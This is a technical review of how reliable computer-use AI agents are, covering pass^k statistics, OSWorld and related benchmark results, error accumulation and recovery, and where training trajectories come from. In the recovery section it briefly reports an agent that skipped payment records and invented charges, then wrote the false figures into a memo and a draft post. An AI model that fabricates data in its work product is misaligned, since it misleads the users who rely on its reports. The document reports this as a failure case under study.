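$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. With seven successes in ten runs, 119 of the 120 groups of three contain a success (99.2%), and 35 contain only successes (29.2%). These differ from the 97.3% and 34.3% calculated by assuming $p$ is exactly 0.7, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of $p$.

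A benchmark averages these figures over many tasks, so the result depends on how failures are spread across them. If an agent always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both measures are 70% for any $k$. Real agents fall between this case and one in which every task has the same chance of success. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded in 70.2% of attempts and solved 61.2% of the tasks all three times, compared with the 34.6% expected if every task had the same chance. GPT-5, running in a framework called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times, so it solved roughly 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

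### Randomness, unclear requests and changing plans

In a study published in April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of this unreliability by changing one part of the set-up at a time and repeating the tasks. They compared the results with two paired tests. For the McNemar test, they counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes per task, from 0 to 3, so it can also detect an improvement from one success to two. It ranks the tasks that changed by the size of the change and adds up the ranks of those that improved. Suppose one task gains two successes, two tasks gain one each, and a fourth loses one. The three smaller changes share the average rank of 2, and the largest has rank 4. The ranks of the improved tasks add up to 8 out of 10, compared with an average of 5 if gains and losses were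 equally likely.

The table gives pass^3 in percent for the three strongest models.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Original instructions, desktop altered in two of three runs | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
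| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

The team tested the effect of randomness in the model by making three smaller models always choose the most probable token. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. UI-TARS succeeded in 29.0% of single attempts, more than its Pass^3 rate, so its results still varied between attempts. Since a model run this way gives the same output for the same input, this suggests that the remaining variation came from the computer. Giving the models a fixed plan as well did not reliably help.

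The altered desktops had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone, and one also had new wallpaper. Claude reliably solved 20 fewer tasks, a statistically significant drop, while the changes for GPT-5 and Kimi could be due to chance. The table understates the effect because one run in each set of three used the normal desktop. Claude's success rate on the altered desktops alone was probably about 4 points lower than on the normal one. Moving the dock also moves the icons an agent has to click, although the team calls these changes cosmetic.

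Clearer instructions helped more. One task was to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could apply to the open document or to all future documents. GPT-5 changed the document, but the verifier checked the program's general setting. To remove such ambiguities, the team had a language model rewrite the instructions using the verifier's code, then corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand. With the new instructions, GPT-5 reliably solved 48 more tasks and Claude 22 more. Kimi's gain of 9 was not significant, though its total number of successes rose significantly.

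Some of this gain came from making tasks easier or correcting the test, rather than from removing ambiguity. One user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty verifier accepted only three. The "clarified" instruction reduced the number to three, and the agent went from no successes to three out of three. Another rewrite supplied the address of a web page that the agent previously had to find. The font example, by contrast, shows a problem that real users would have.

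The last two conditions in the table tested the effect of varying plans. After several attempts, a language model compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan for the next runs. Two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude did worse after the first round and had not fully recovered after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that varying strategies are a key cause of unreliability. But the written plans contained lessons from earlier failures, so GPT-5 may have improved because its plans were better rather than more alike. The plans and retries also relied on the verifier's verdicts, which an agent would not have in ordinary use.

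No published work appears to repeat these experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Higher success rates limit how unreliable agents can be on short tasks. In November 2026, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reported a success rate of 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with an improved harness around an existing Anthropic model. At that rate, at most 19.5% of the tasks could fail at least once in three attempts, so pass^3 would be at least 80.5%. Long tasks have many more steps at which an agent can fail.

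### How errors accumulate

If each step of a task succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $q^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would complete 30 steps $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$ of the time and 318 steps $0.99^{318} \approx 4\%$ of the time. To complete 318 steps half the time, it would need 99.78% accuracy per step.

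The figure of 318 is the average number of steps Claude Opus 4.7 took per task, with one action per step, in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office workflows. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks. This result is consistent with the formula, because the 99% accuracy was only an assumption and 99.38% would give about 14%, but the formula is misleading for other reasons.

One is that an agent can undo mistakes. If it makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of success becomes

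$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps in a 318-step task, repairing half of them raises its chance of success from 4% to 20%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 73%. This calculation leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. It also assumes that any unrepaired mistake makes the task fail, although scrolling too far, for example, usually causes only a brief delay.

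Errors are also not independent, which can make the formula too optimistic or too pessimistic. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks. The best of the four agents tested completed 31% of the chains. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 complete roughly 80% of OSWorld tasks one at a time, which suggests they would complete about half of the chains if errors were independent. The comparison is rough because the chains use only some of the OSWorld tasks. However, an agent working through a chain also has to keep track of unfinished work and deal with the effects of its earlier changes.

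### Where agents get stuck

A single pass or fail at the end of a long task gives little information about what went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, which the agent has to complete in order. People labelled each step of recorded attempts with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on the subgoal or completed it. The researchers used the resulting 67,264 labels to check an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored new attempts by 14 models. A task counts as complete if the agent completes every feasible subgoal.

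The table shows results from September 2026 for eight of the models. The four middle columns give the percentage of each kind of step that made progress. The last column gives the average number of steps spent on an impossible subgoal, such as choosing a menu option that does not exist.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard | Scrolling | Steps on an impossible subgoal |
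|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 88.0 | 44.9 | 93.0 | 91.1 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0 | 83.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 | – | 20.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1 | 72.4 | 53.9 | 76.6 | 78.6 | 22.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 20.2 |
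| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 80.7 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks, but with only 305 tasks, the differences among the top four models could be due to chance. Their weaknesses differ more than their scores. Fewer than half of Sonnet 5's drags made progress, and it persisted with impossible subgoals about four times as long as Opus 5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol's keyboard and scrolling steps were less productive than those of the Claude models. Opus 5 sometimes strayed from the task, once taking 59 irrelevant steps, although it still finished that task. MiniMax M3 often failed at basic clicks, such as on the "x" that closes a window.

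A well-executed step can still make no progress, because an accurate click may follow from a bad plan. The judge is also less reliable at judging progress. It agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other on whether a subgoal was complete (94.1% versus 95.6%), but clearly less well on whether a step made progress or a subgoal was feasible.

Failures also cluster strongly within tasks. Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. If success on each subgoal were independent of the others, it would complete all 9.2 subgoals of an average task only about 24% of the time, but it completed 75.7% of tasks. One likely reason is that an agent stuck on one subgoal also misses those that depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals (93.1%) but slightly fewer whole tasks, so its failures were spread over more tasks or came later in them.

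In 79 of the tasks, the agents worked on unfamiliar versions of Linux and unfamiliar desktops. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 32.9% of these, compared with 66.7% of the tasks with less common applications. Sonnet 5 also did worse on the unfamiliar systems (60.8% versus 82.1%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better (78.5% versus 76.1%). The two groups contain different tasks, so the gaps may not be due to the interface alone.

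### How often agents recover

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can recover from a mistake and complete the task. Experts examined failed OSWorld attempts by 12 agents, identified the action that had caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The team then replayed each attempt to a point shortly after the mistake, gave the tested agent the history as if it were its own, and let it continue. The benchmark has 1,216 such cases. The table shows how often, in percent, agents recognised the mistake on taking over and how often they completed the task. The team trained the two RoTS models itself, using examples of recovery.

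| Agent | Recognised the mistake | Completed, one step after it | Completed, five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B for grounding | 34.6 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 37.2 | 25.9 |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9 | 36.6 | 26.7 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 41.8 | 33.2 |

Four more steps in the wrong direction reduced every agent's success rate by a fifth to about a third. GPT-5.1 recognised mistakes equally often with and without a separate grounding model, but it completed far more tasks with one because it could click accurately enough to repair those mistakes.

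Newer models also struggle to recover from their own failures. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) applied a similar method to longer tasks across several applications. GPT-5.5 rescued 21.7% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. In one failure, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven payment records and invented charges. It put the false figures in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

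The team repeated the test with hints to find out what prevented recovery. Telling GPT-5.5 that there was a mistake raised its recovery rate to 27.5%, and also telling it where the mistake was and what kind raised the rate to 42.0%. Finding the mistake was therefore a large part of the problem, but most attempts failed even with the fuller hint. The agents kept only the last 20 screenshots, and none of the six models rescued a task once the mistake was 25 steps back, though this result is based on very few cases for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

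These studies underestimate how often agents correct themselves because they sample only failed attempts, which leaves out mistakes that agents noticed and fixed in successful ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026), which covers language-model agents more generally, reports that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. This is another sign that errors within an attempt are not independent.

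An agent can also try to return to an earlier state and continue from there. *Lost in Recovery* tests whether the agent has restored that state by replaying the remaining actions of a successful attempt, which should complete the task if it has. This catches hidden changes, such as an altered settings file, that would not show up in a screenshot. Agents rarely returned to an earlier state unprompted, but an explicit instruction to do so raised the rate by about 18 points on average. The effect on whole-task success was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8% on OSWorld, which is within the variation between runs, and EvoCUA-32B, which was poor at restoring states, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%.

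### What training on recovery adds

Ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes for agents to learn from. To produce more mistakes, Bu and colleagues had existing agents attempt 20,000 tasks, then restarted from selected points in those attempts. In successful attempts, they restarted where the agent seemed likely to go wrong, to discover new errors. In failed ones, they restarted from the mistake and gave the agent advice on how to recover. They kept only the steps AI judges considered correct.

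To measure the effect of the recovery examples, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 examples at a time. The table gives results in percent. Pass^4 is the share of OSWorld tasks solved in all four attempts.

| Training examples | Tasks completed after a mistake | OSWorld success rate | OSWorld pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 10.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| 10% replaced by people correcting their own mistakes | 11.5 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
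| 10% replaced by agents correcting agents' mistakes | 19.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| All examples from agents, 10% of them recoveries | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

Using recovery examples from agents instead of people, with nothing else changed, raised the success rate after a mistake from 11.5% to 19.5%. Bu and colleagues attribute this to people and agents making different mistakes. More recovery examples did not always help, and a model trained with 30% recovery examples did worse on OSWorld than one trained with none.

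Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit for the more recent Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After training on 8,577 recoveries, the model rescued 10.33% of its own failures, up from 0.35%, and its success rate on full tasks rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on successful demonstrations raised the success rate to 13.8% but left the recovery rate at 0.35%. The recovery-trained model still rescued no task in which the mistake was 20 or more steps back.

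## Where interaction data come from and why they are scarce

Developers can train a language model on text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone keeps a record of each click together with the screen that prompted it. According to the paper *UI-TARS* (2025), this is the main reason agents have not scaled up as language models have. Someone has to produce these records, called trajectories, on purpose, and their choices determine which interfaces, mistakes and interruptions the training data contain.

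### What a recording contains and what it costs

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains records of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Each record has a goal in plain language, a list of actions and a saved copy of every page. Each action consists of a page element and an operation on it, such as typing "Dentist" in a title field. The copies include each page's code, layout and network traffic, so other researchers can redraw the pages later, as the GUI-Perturbed experiment did.

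Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk practised each task before recording it. At every step they selected an element, and the recording tool held back the click until they had chosen an operation. For actions that would affect other people, such as booking an appointment, the tool could record a click without performing it. Deng and colleagues then checked all 2,411 recordings. They discarded 61, corrected the task description in 390 and removed unnecessary steps from 187.

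Workers earned 80 cents for each approved task, so the demonstrations in the final set cost only about $1,880 in fees. That figure excludes the time the researchers spent choosing websites, screening every proposed task and reviewing every step.

Desktop tasks are longer and harder to record. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs in the background on the annotator's own computer and captures video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. A single task can produce thousands of raw signals, which software merges into typed text, drags and scrolls. The software also matches each click with a screenshot from before the pointer started moving. In the frame just before the click, the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

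A labelled screenshot takes much less work to produce than a recorded task. A program can open a page, read the position, type and text of each control from the page's code, and save them with the image. Nobody has to think up a goal, log in, finish the task or check whether each click was necessary.

### The imbalance in UI-TARS's data

*UI-TARS* lists 18.4 million labelled screen elements but only 151,400 action traces, its term for trajectories. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

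| Platform | Labelled elements | Traces | Average steps | Recorded actions | Elements per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 14.8 million | 6,400 | 7.1 | 45,000 | 326 |
| Mobile | 2.5 million | 145,000 | 9.6 | 1.39 million | 1.8 |
| Desktop | 1.1 million | 0 | – | 0 | – |

There are about 13 labelled elements for every recorded action. The ratio of elements to traces is about 120 to 1, but this overstates the imbalance because each trace contains several actions. The balance also varies widely by platform. Phones had a little over half as many recorded actions as labelled elements, the web had very few actions, and desktops had none.

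These counts seem to cover only public datasets. The team also made its own recordings on PCs, averaging 14.9 steps each, but did not say how many. The developers of the leading commercial agents disclose even less about their training data, so the public evidence of scarcity mostly concerns other developers.

### From 137 websites to 833 apps

Mind2Web was split into training and test data to measure how well models generalize to new websites. Deng and colleagues trained models on 1,009 tasks, then tested them on 252 other tasks on websites from the training data, 177 on new websites in fields the training data covered, such as travel, and 912 in two fields excluded from training. The table gives the percentage of steps in which a model chose both the right element and the right operation.

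| Model | Familiar websites | New websites | New fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4, shown three examples | 36.2 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5, shown three examples | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 |

The trained model did about 13 points worse on new websites than on familiar ones, whether or not the field was also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the variety of website designs rather than unfamiliar subject matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did not have this training, provide a rough check on whether the three groups of tasks were equally hard. GPT-3.5 did about as well on all three, but GPT-4, which attempted only 50 tasks per group, also did worse on new websites and fields. Some of the trained model's gap may therefore be due to harder tasks in those groups.

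The score on familiar websites may also be too high. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports substantial overlap between the test tasks on these websites and the training tasks. To correct this, the paper pools the two sets, compares all tasks on the same website, and keeps the least similar ones for testing.

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), released a month after Mind2Web, contains 715,142 recordings, about 300 times as many. Workers controlled an emulated phone with a mouse and keyboard, starting from a random screen. Some workers also described short stretches of existing recordings, such as "add item to cart", which produced 26,303 short examples without anyone repeating a task. But the collection is much less varied than its size suggests, because 625,542 of its recordings (87%) cover only 306 instructions, about 2,000 recordings each.

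Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) prioritized variety over volume in AndroidControl, the dataset they present in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. It contains 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 apps. Twenty annotators spent a year collecting it, after several weeks of training each. Before every action, they typed what they were about to do, such as "set the hours to 6", so the dataset can test models that receive only the overall goal as well as models that also receive an instruction for each step.

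### How accuracy grew with demonstrations

Li and colleagues trained PaLM 2S, a Google language model, on random samples of AndroidControl and measured the percentage of steps it got right. The model worked from the accessibility tree, without screenshots. In the table, "familiar" means test data of the same kind as the training data, and "unfamiliar" is the average over three test sets with new apps, new tasks or new categories of app.

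| Demonstrations | Goal only, familiar | Goal only, unfamiliar | With step instructions, familiar | With step instructions, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

When the model received only the goal, it did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar data with 10 demonstrations, but 12 points worse on unfamiliar data with the full training set. The gap is smaller with step instructions because finding a named control is similar in every app, while the route to a goal differs.

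Li and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N.$$

When the model receives only the goal, each tenfold increase in demonstrations adds about 13 points on familiar data and 9 on unfamiliar data (the slope $\beta$ implied by the published scores).

To complete five-step tasks 95% of the time, an agent needs $0.95^{1/5} \approx 99\%$ accuracy per step if any mistake makes the task fail. Extrapolating from their results, Li and colleagues estimate that reaching this accuracy would take 2 million demonstrations on familiar data and 150 million on unfamiliar data. At AndroidControl's pace of 15,283 demonstrations a year, the same team would need about 130 years to collect the smaller set and 9,800 years to collect the larger one.

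The second estimate is probably too low for a model trained this way. On unfamiliar data, each tenfold increase in demonstrations, from 10 to 10,000, added less than the one before (11.9, 8.7 and 6.8 points). On familiar data, the gains were 12.7, 14.3 and 12.0 points. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, and the scoring can reject a valid route that differs from the recorded one.

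No published work appears to repeat this experiment with a current model. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 84.5% of whole tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. The forecast of 150 million therefore applies to a weaker model that started with far less knowledge of interfaces. The widening gap between familiar and unfamiliar apps is a more useful finding, though it too needs testing on newer models.

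### Longer tasks and recorded reasoning

In August 2025, OpenCUA's AgentNet dataset brought large-scale human recordings to the desktop. It has about 12,000 tasks from Windows and 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu Linux. Annotators had to demonstrate tasks with more than 15 steps, and reviewers rejected those with fewer than five.

| Dataset | Recordings | Different instructions | Apps and websites | Average steps |
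|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 2,350 | 137 | 7.3 |
| Android in the Wild | 715,142 | 30,378 | At least 357 | 6.5 |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 14,548 | 833 | 5.5 |
| AgentNet | 22,625 | – | Over 330 | 18.6 |

Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2-VL on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, and it completed 9.8% of tasks in OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. When they trained it on 10,000 Ubuntu recordings and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it completed 18.5%. The Windows and macOS recordings evidently didn't prevent the model from improving on Ubuntu, but their exact contribution is unclear because the number of Ubuntu recordings also increased.

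A model trained on about 27,000 recordings of clicks, without any reasoning, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, so Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain each step. Claude compared the screens before and after the action, marked wrong or redundant steps so that the trained model would not learn to copy them, and wrote reasoning that could have led to each correct action.

A model that already knows the recorded action may write an explanation that merely justifies it. To avoid this, *UI-TARS* also had an early version of its model generate several pairs of reasoning and action without seeing the recorded action, then kept the reasoning that led to the correct one. This reasoning is more likely to be truly connected to the action, though a model can still choose the correct action for a bad reason.

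In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues combined nine public datasets into 1.26 million samples. Many of these are single labelled elements or questions about a screen rather than full trajectories. One of the nine is ScaleCUA, a cross-platform dataset by Liu, Xie and colleagues. It is separate from the SCALECUA project. Zhou and colleagues also added 82,000 samples from attempts by GPT-5.5 and two Qwen models, keeping only attempts that a verifier had accepted.

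They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on some of the GPT-5.5 attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition | Desktop | Browser | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 5,000 | About 2,000 | About 1,000 |
| Before training, reasoning off | 22.6 | 4.4 | 14.6 |
| Before training, reasoning on | 27.1 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| After training on actions only | 37.2 | 48.7 | 21.4 |
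| After training on actions and reasoning | 44.8 | 60.0 | 26.8 |

The browser result rose from 4.4% to 60.0%, but some of that gain came from turning reasoning on. Compared with the original model using its own reasoning, training added 18 points on the desktop, 45 in the browser and 13 on phones. These are large gains for a few thousand samples. But the desktop and phone tests used the same applications as the training data, so they do not show whether the model could operate unfamiliar software.

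### Agents that label their own attempts

Using agents to make the recordings avoids most of the human work. *UI-TARS* describes one such cycle:

1. People and a language model write a set of tasks.
2. The current agent attempts them on hundreds of virtual PCs.
3. Simple rules remove attempts with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that change nothing.
4. A vision-language model scores the remaining attempts and discards the weak ones.
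5. People inspect some of the rest, find the first mistake and keep only the steps before it.
6. The team trains the agent on what is left, revises the tasks and starts again.

Instructions can also be written after the actions are recorded. For OS-Genesis, a set of 2,451 phone and web tasks, an agent first explored the software, and a model then wrote instructions to match what the agent had done. Every instruction therefore describes something the software can do, but the tasks may not be ones that people want done.

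The yield of either method depends on the agent, and the error rate also depends on the verifier. Suppose the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, and the verifier accepts a share $s$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures. The share of wrong recordings among those it accepts is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

If a verifier accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time, 11% of the accepted recordings are failures. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, as it might in unfamiliar software, half of them are failures. The verifier therefore filters least reliably where new data would be most useful.

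*UI-TARS* reports neither a yield nor an error rate for its cycle. In TimeWarp, GPT-5 produced 757 usable recordings from 768 attempts, but it had the expected answers and corrected plans, so this result does not indicate the usual yield. Ishmam and Marino report that their verifiers agreed with GPT-5.1's judgement on 99.87% of the recordings. A judge that accepted every attempt would have agreed with the verifiers about 98.6% of the time, so the reported rate is only a slight improvement.

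Zhou and colleagues did not fully audit the verifiers behind their training data, and a model judges some of the tasks, so the data may include failed attempts. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), which reviews earlier work before presenting a phone agent, describes a general shift from human annotation to generated and checked data. It lists coverage, quality control and verifier reliability as unsolved problems.

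### Tutorials and screen recordings

The web has many illustrated software tutorials. To find them, *UI-TARS* trained a small text classifier on hand-picked examples and ran it over two large collections of web pages. A language model then removed false matches, filters removed duplicates and advertisements, and a language model rewrote the text. This produced about 6 million tutorials, averaging 510 tokens of text and 3.3 images each.

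A tutorial may tell the reader to "open Settings and choose Privacy" without giving the position of either control, and its pictures may show an older version of the software. To turn it into a trajectory, an agent has to follow the instructions in working software while a program records the screens and actions, and a verifier has to check the result. AgentTrek produced 10,398 web trajectories this way, with an average of 12.1 steps. *UI-TARS* instead trained its model directly on tutorials to teach it how people describe and order the steps of a task, but did not measure how much the tutorials contributed to the agent's success rate.

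Screen recordings show every intermediate screen but usually contain no record of the mouse and keyboard. A model can try to infer the missing action from the frames before and after it:

$$p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}).$$

An inverse dynamics model predicts the click, keystroke or scroll that occurred between two frames of a screen recording. Researchers first train it on recordings with known actions, such as AgentNet's, and then run it on ordinary videos to predict an action for each pair of frames. Another model then writes a goal for the sequence of actions, which completes the trajectory.

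Some errors in inferring actions from video are unavoidable because different actions can produce the same screen. A person can reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut or through the history menu. A notification may also appear without any action. *UI-TARS* includes a related training exercise in which the model compares two consecutive screenshots, describes what changed and decides whether someone acted. The training data include animations and background updates so that the model learns not to attribute every change to a click. *UI-TARS* reports no accuracy for this exercise and does not use it to turn videos into trajectories, so it does not show how many usable trajectories this would produce or how much they would help.

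### Recordings go out of date

When a calendar's "New event" button moves into a menu, an old recording still shows a correct click on the old screen and can still teach a model to recognise buttons. But replaying the recording on the new version will produce a click in the wrong place, and the model will not learn from it to open the menu first. For this reason, Ishmam and Marino say that trajectories cannot be reused across versions of a website, and they save written plans instead.

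Labelled elements are easier to replace than trajectories when a page is redesigned. A program can read the elements' new positions from the page's code, but someone has to perform the task again to produce a new trajectory. Zhang and colleagues' test scripts give some indication of how often that might be necessary on commercial websites, since 98 of them broke again within about six months of repair.

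Rawles and colleagues trained an agent on recordings from Android 10 to 12 and tested it on Android 13. It got 63.2% of the actions right, compared with 73.1% when the training and test data came from the same mix of versions. The two tests contained different recordings, so the new Android version may not account for the whole difference. The agent was a small model trained from scratch in 2023, and a modern model with broader training would probably lose less accuracy.

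Mind2Web saves complete pages, which keeps old tasks usable for research. But the tasks still become outdated, and a saved website can respond only to actions captured in the recording. An agent that takes a different but valid route will need pages that were not saved.

### What the recordings leave out

Mind2Web contains few of the interruptions that cause agents a lot of trouble, because Deng and colleagues deliberately excluded them. Workers closed pop-ups and solved CAPTCHAs before they started recording, and the researchers later deleted steps such as closing an advertisement. This made the recordings easier to score, but a model trained on them has few chances to learn how to dismiss a cookie banner.

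Mistakes are also rare in these data. Annotators for both large Android datasets were told to avoid unnecessary actions. Wang and colleagues relaxed this rule for AgentNet and used mistakes as material for reasoning about errors. For *UI-TARS*, annotators corrected the agent's mistakes and also labeled the best next step after each one, such as reopening a web page the agent had closed by accident.

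English dominates the older datasets. Mind2Web consists mostly of English-language websites popular in the United States, and all the instructions in Android in the Wild are in English. Kimi-VL almost always failed with German text in OpenApps, possibly because of this lack of other languages. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did as well in German as in English, though, so the effect must depend on the model's other training.

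Specialist software is also poorly covered. Zhou and colleagues' collection has about 36,000 desktop training tasks, of which 2,479 use professional applications, spread over 41 programs. All the desktop tasks run on Linux. This may be one reason why Qwen3.8-27B completed 59.2% of tasks in OSWorld but only 37.0% in WindowsAgentArena, a similar test on Windows. Claude Opus 5's score dropped much less, from 78.7% to 72.4%. The two tests use different tasks, so the lower scores on Windows could be due to unfamiliar software, harder tasks or both.

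### More data or more varied data

Training on more recordings improved agents in both AndroidControl and OpenCUA. But in AndroidControl, accuracy rose more slowly on unfamiliar apps than on familiar ones, even though the training data covered hundreds of apps. Larger random samples also contained more apps, so the results don't separate the effect of more recordings from that of more apps. They give little reason to expect that recording the same apps more often would close the gap.

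Android in the Wild provides more direct evidence that varied training data matter. In the part of the dataset with 306 instructions and hundreds of thousands of recordings, the agent did better than average on familiar instructions and worse than average on new ones. Rawles and colleagues attribute this to the small number of distinct instructions. More examples can even make performance worse, as Wang and colleagues found in GUI-Perturbed when they enlarged the training set of altered pages.

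Like variety, recorded reasoning can improve training data without adding volume. Adding reasoning to the same GPT-5.5 attempts raised Qwen3.5-4B's results by 5 to 11 points, and OpenCUA's raw recordings were almost useless without it. A strong teacher that explains its actions may therefore be more useful than a larger collection of unexplained actions.

None of these studies varied the number of apps while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. AndroidControl would make this possible. One model could learn from 1,000 demonstrations in 50 apps and another from 1,000 in 700 apps, with both tested on apps that neither had seen.

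## Test environments and what their scores show

A success rate measures an agent's performance in one environment. An agent that adds appointments perfectly to a copy of the web calendar may never have encountered a login page or an event that a colleague has just moved. Researchers use four kinds of test environment, which differ in realism, cost, and how exactly an experimenter can repeat a test.

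| Environment | Example | Realism | Repeatability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded screens | Mind2Web | Real pages, but only the recorded route exists | Exact | Making the recordings |
| Copies of websites | WebArena, REAL | Working sites with prepared users and data | High after a reset | Building and hosting the copies |
| Virtual machines with real software | OSWorld | Real programs on a computer with little else on it | High, except where a task needs the internet | Running a separate machine for each attempt |
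| Live websites | Online-Mind2Web | The sites that people use | Low | Judging attempts and replacing outdated tasks |

In tests with recorded screens, the experimenter shows the agent a saved screen and compares its next action with the recorded one. This takes few resources because no application has to run. But an agent loses marks for taking a different valid route, and it never has to deal with its own mistakes, because the next saved screen appears whatever it clicks.

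Copies of websites respond to every click. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other services. The copy of Wikipedia alone needs 89 GB of storage. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) has 112 tasks on imitations of 11 popular websites, with data that start out the same every time. OpenApps and TimeWarp are similar copies that also let the experimenter change the interface.

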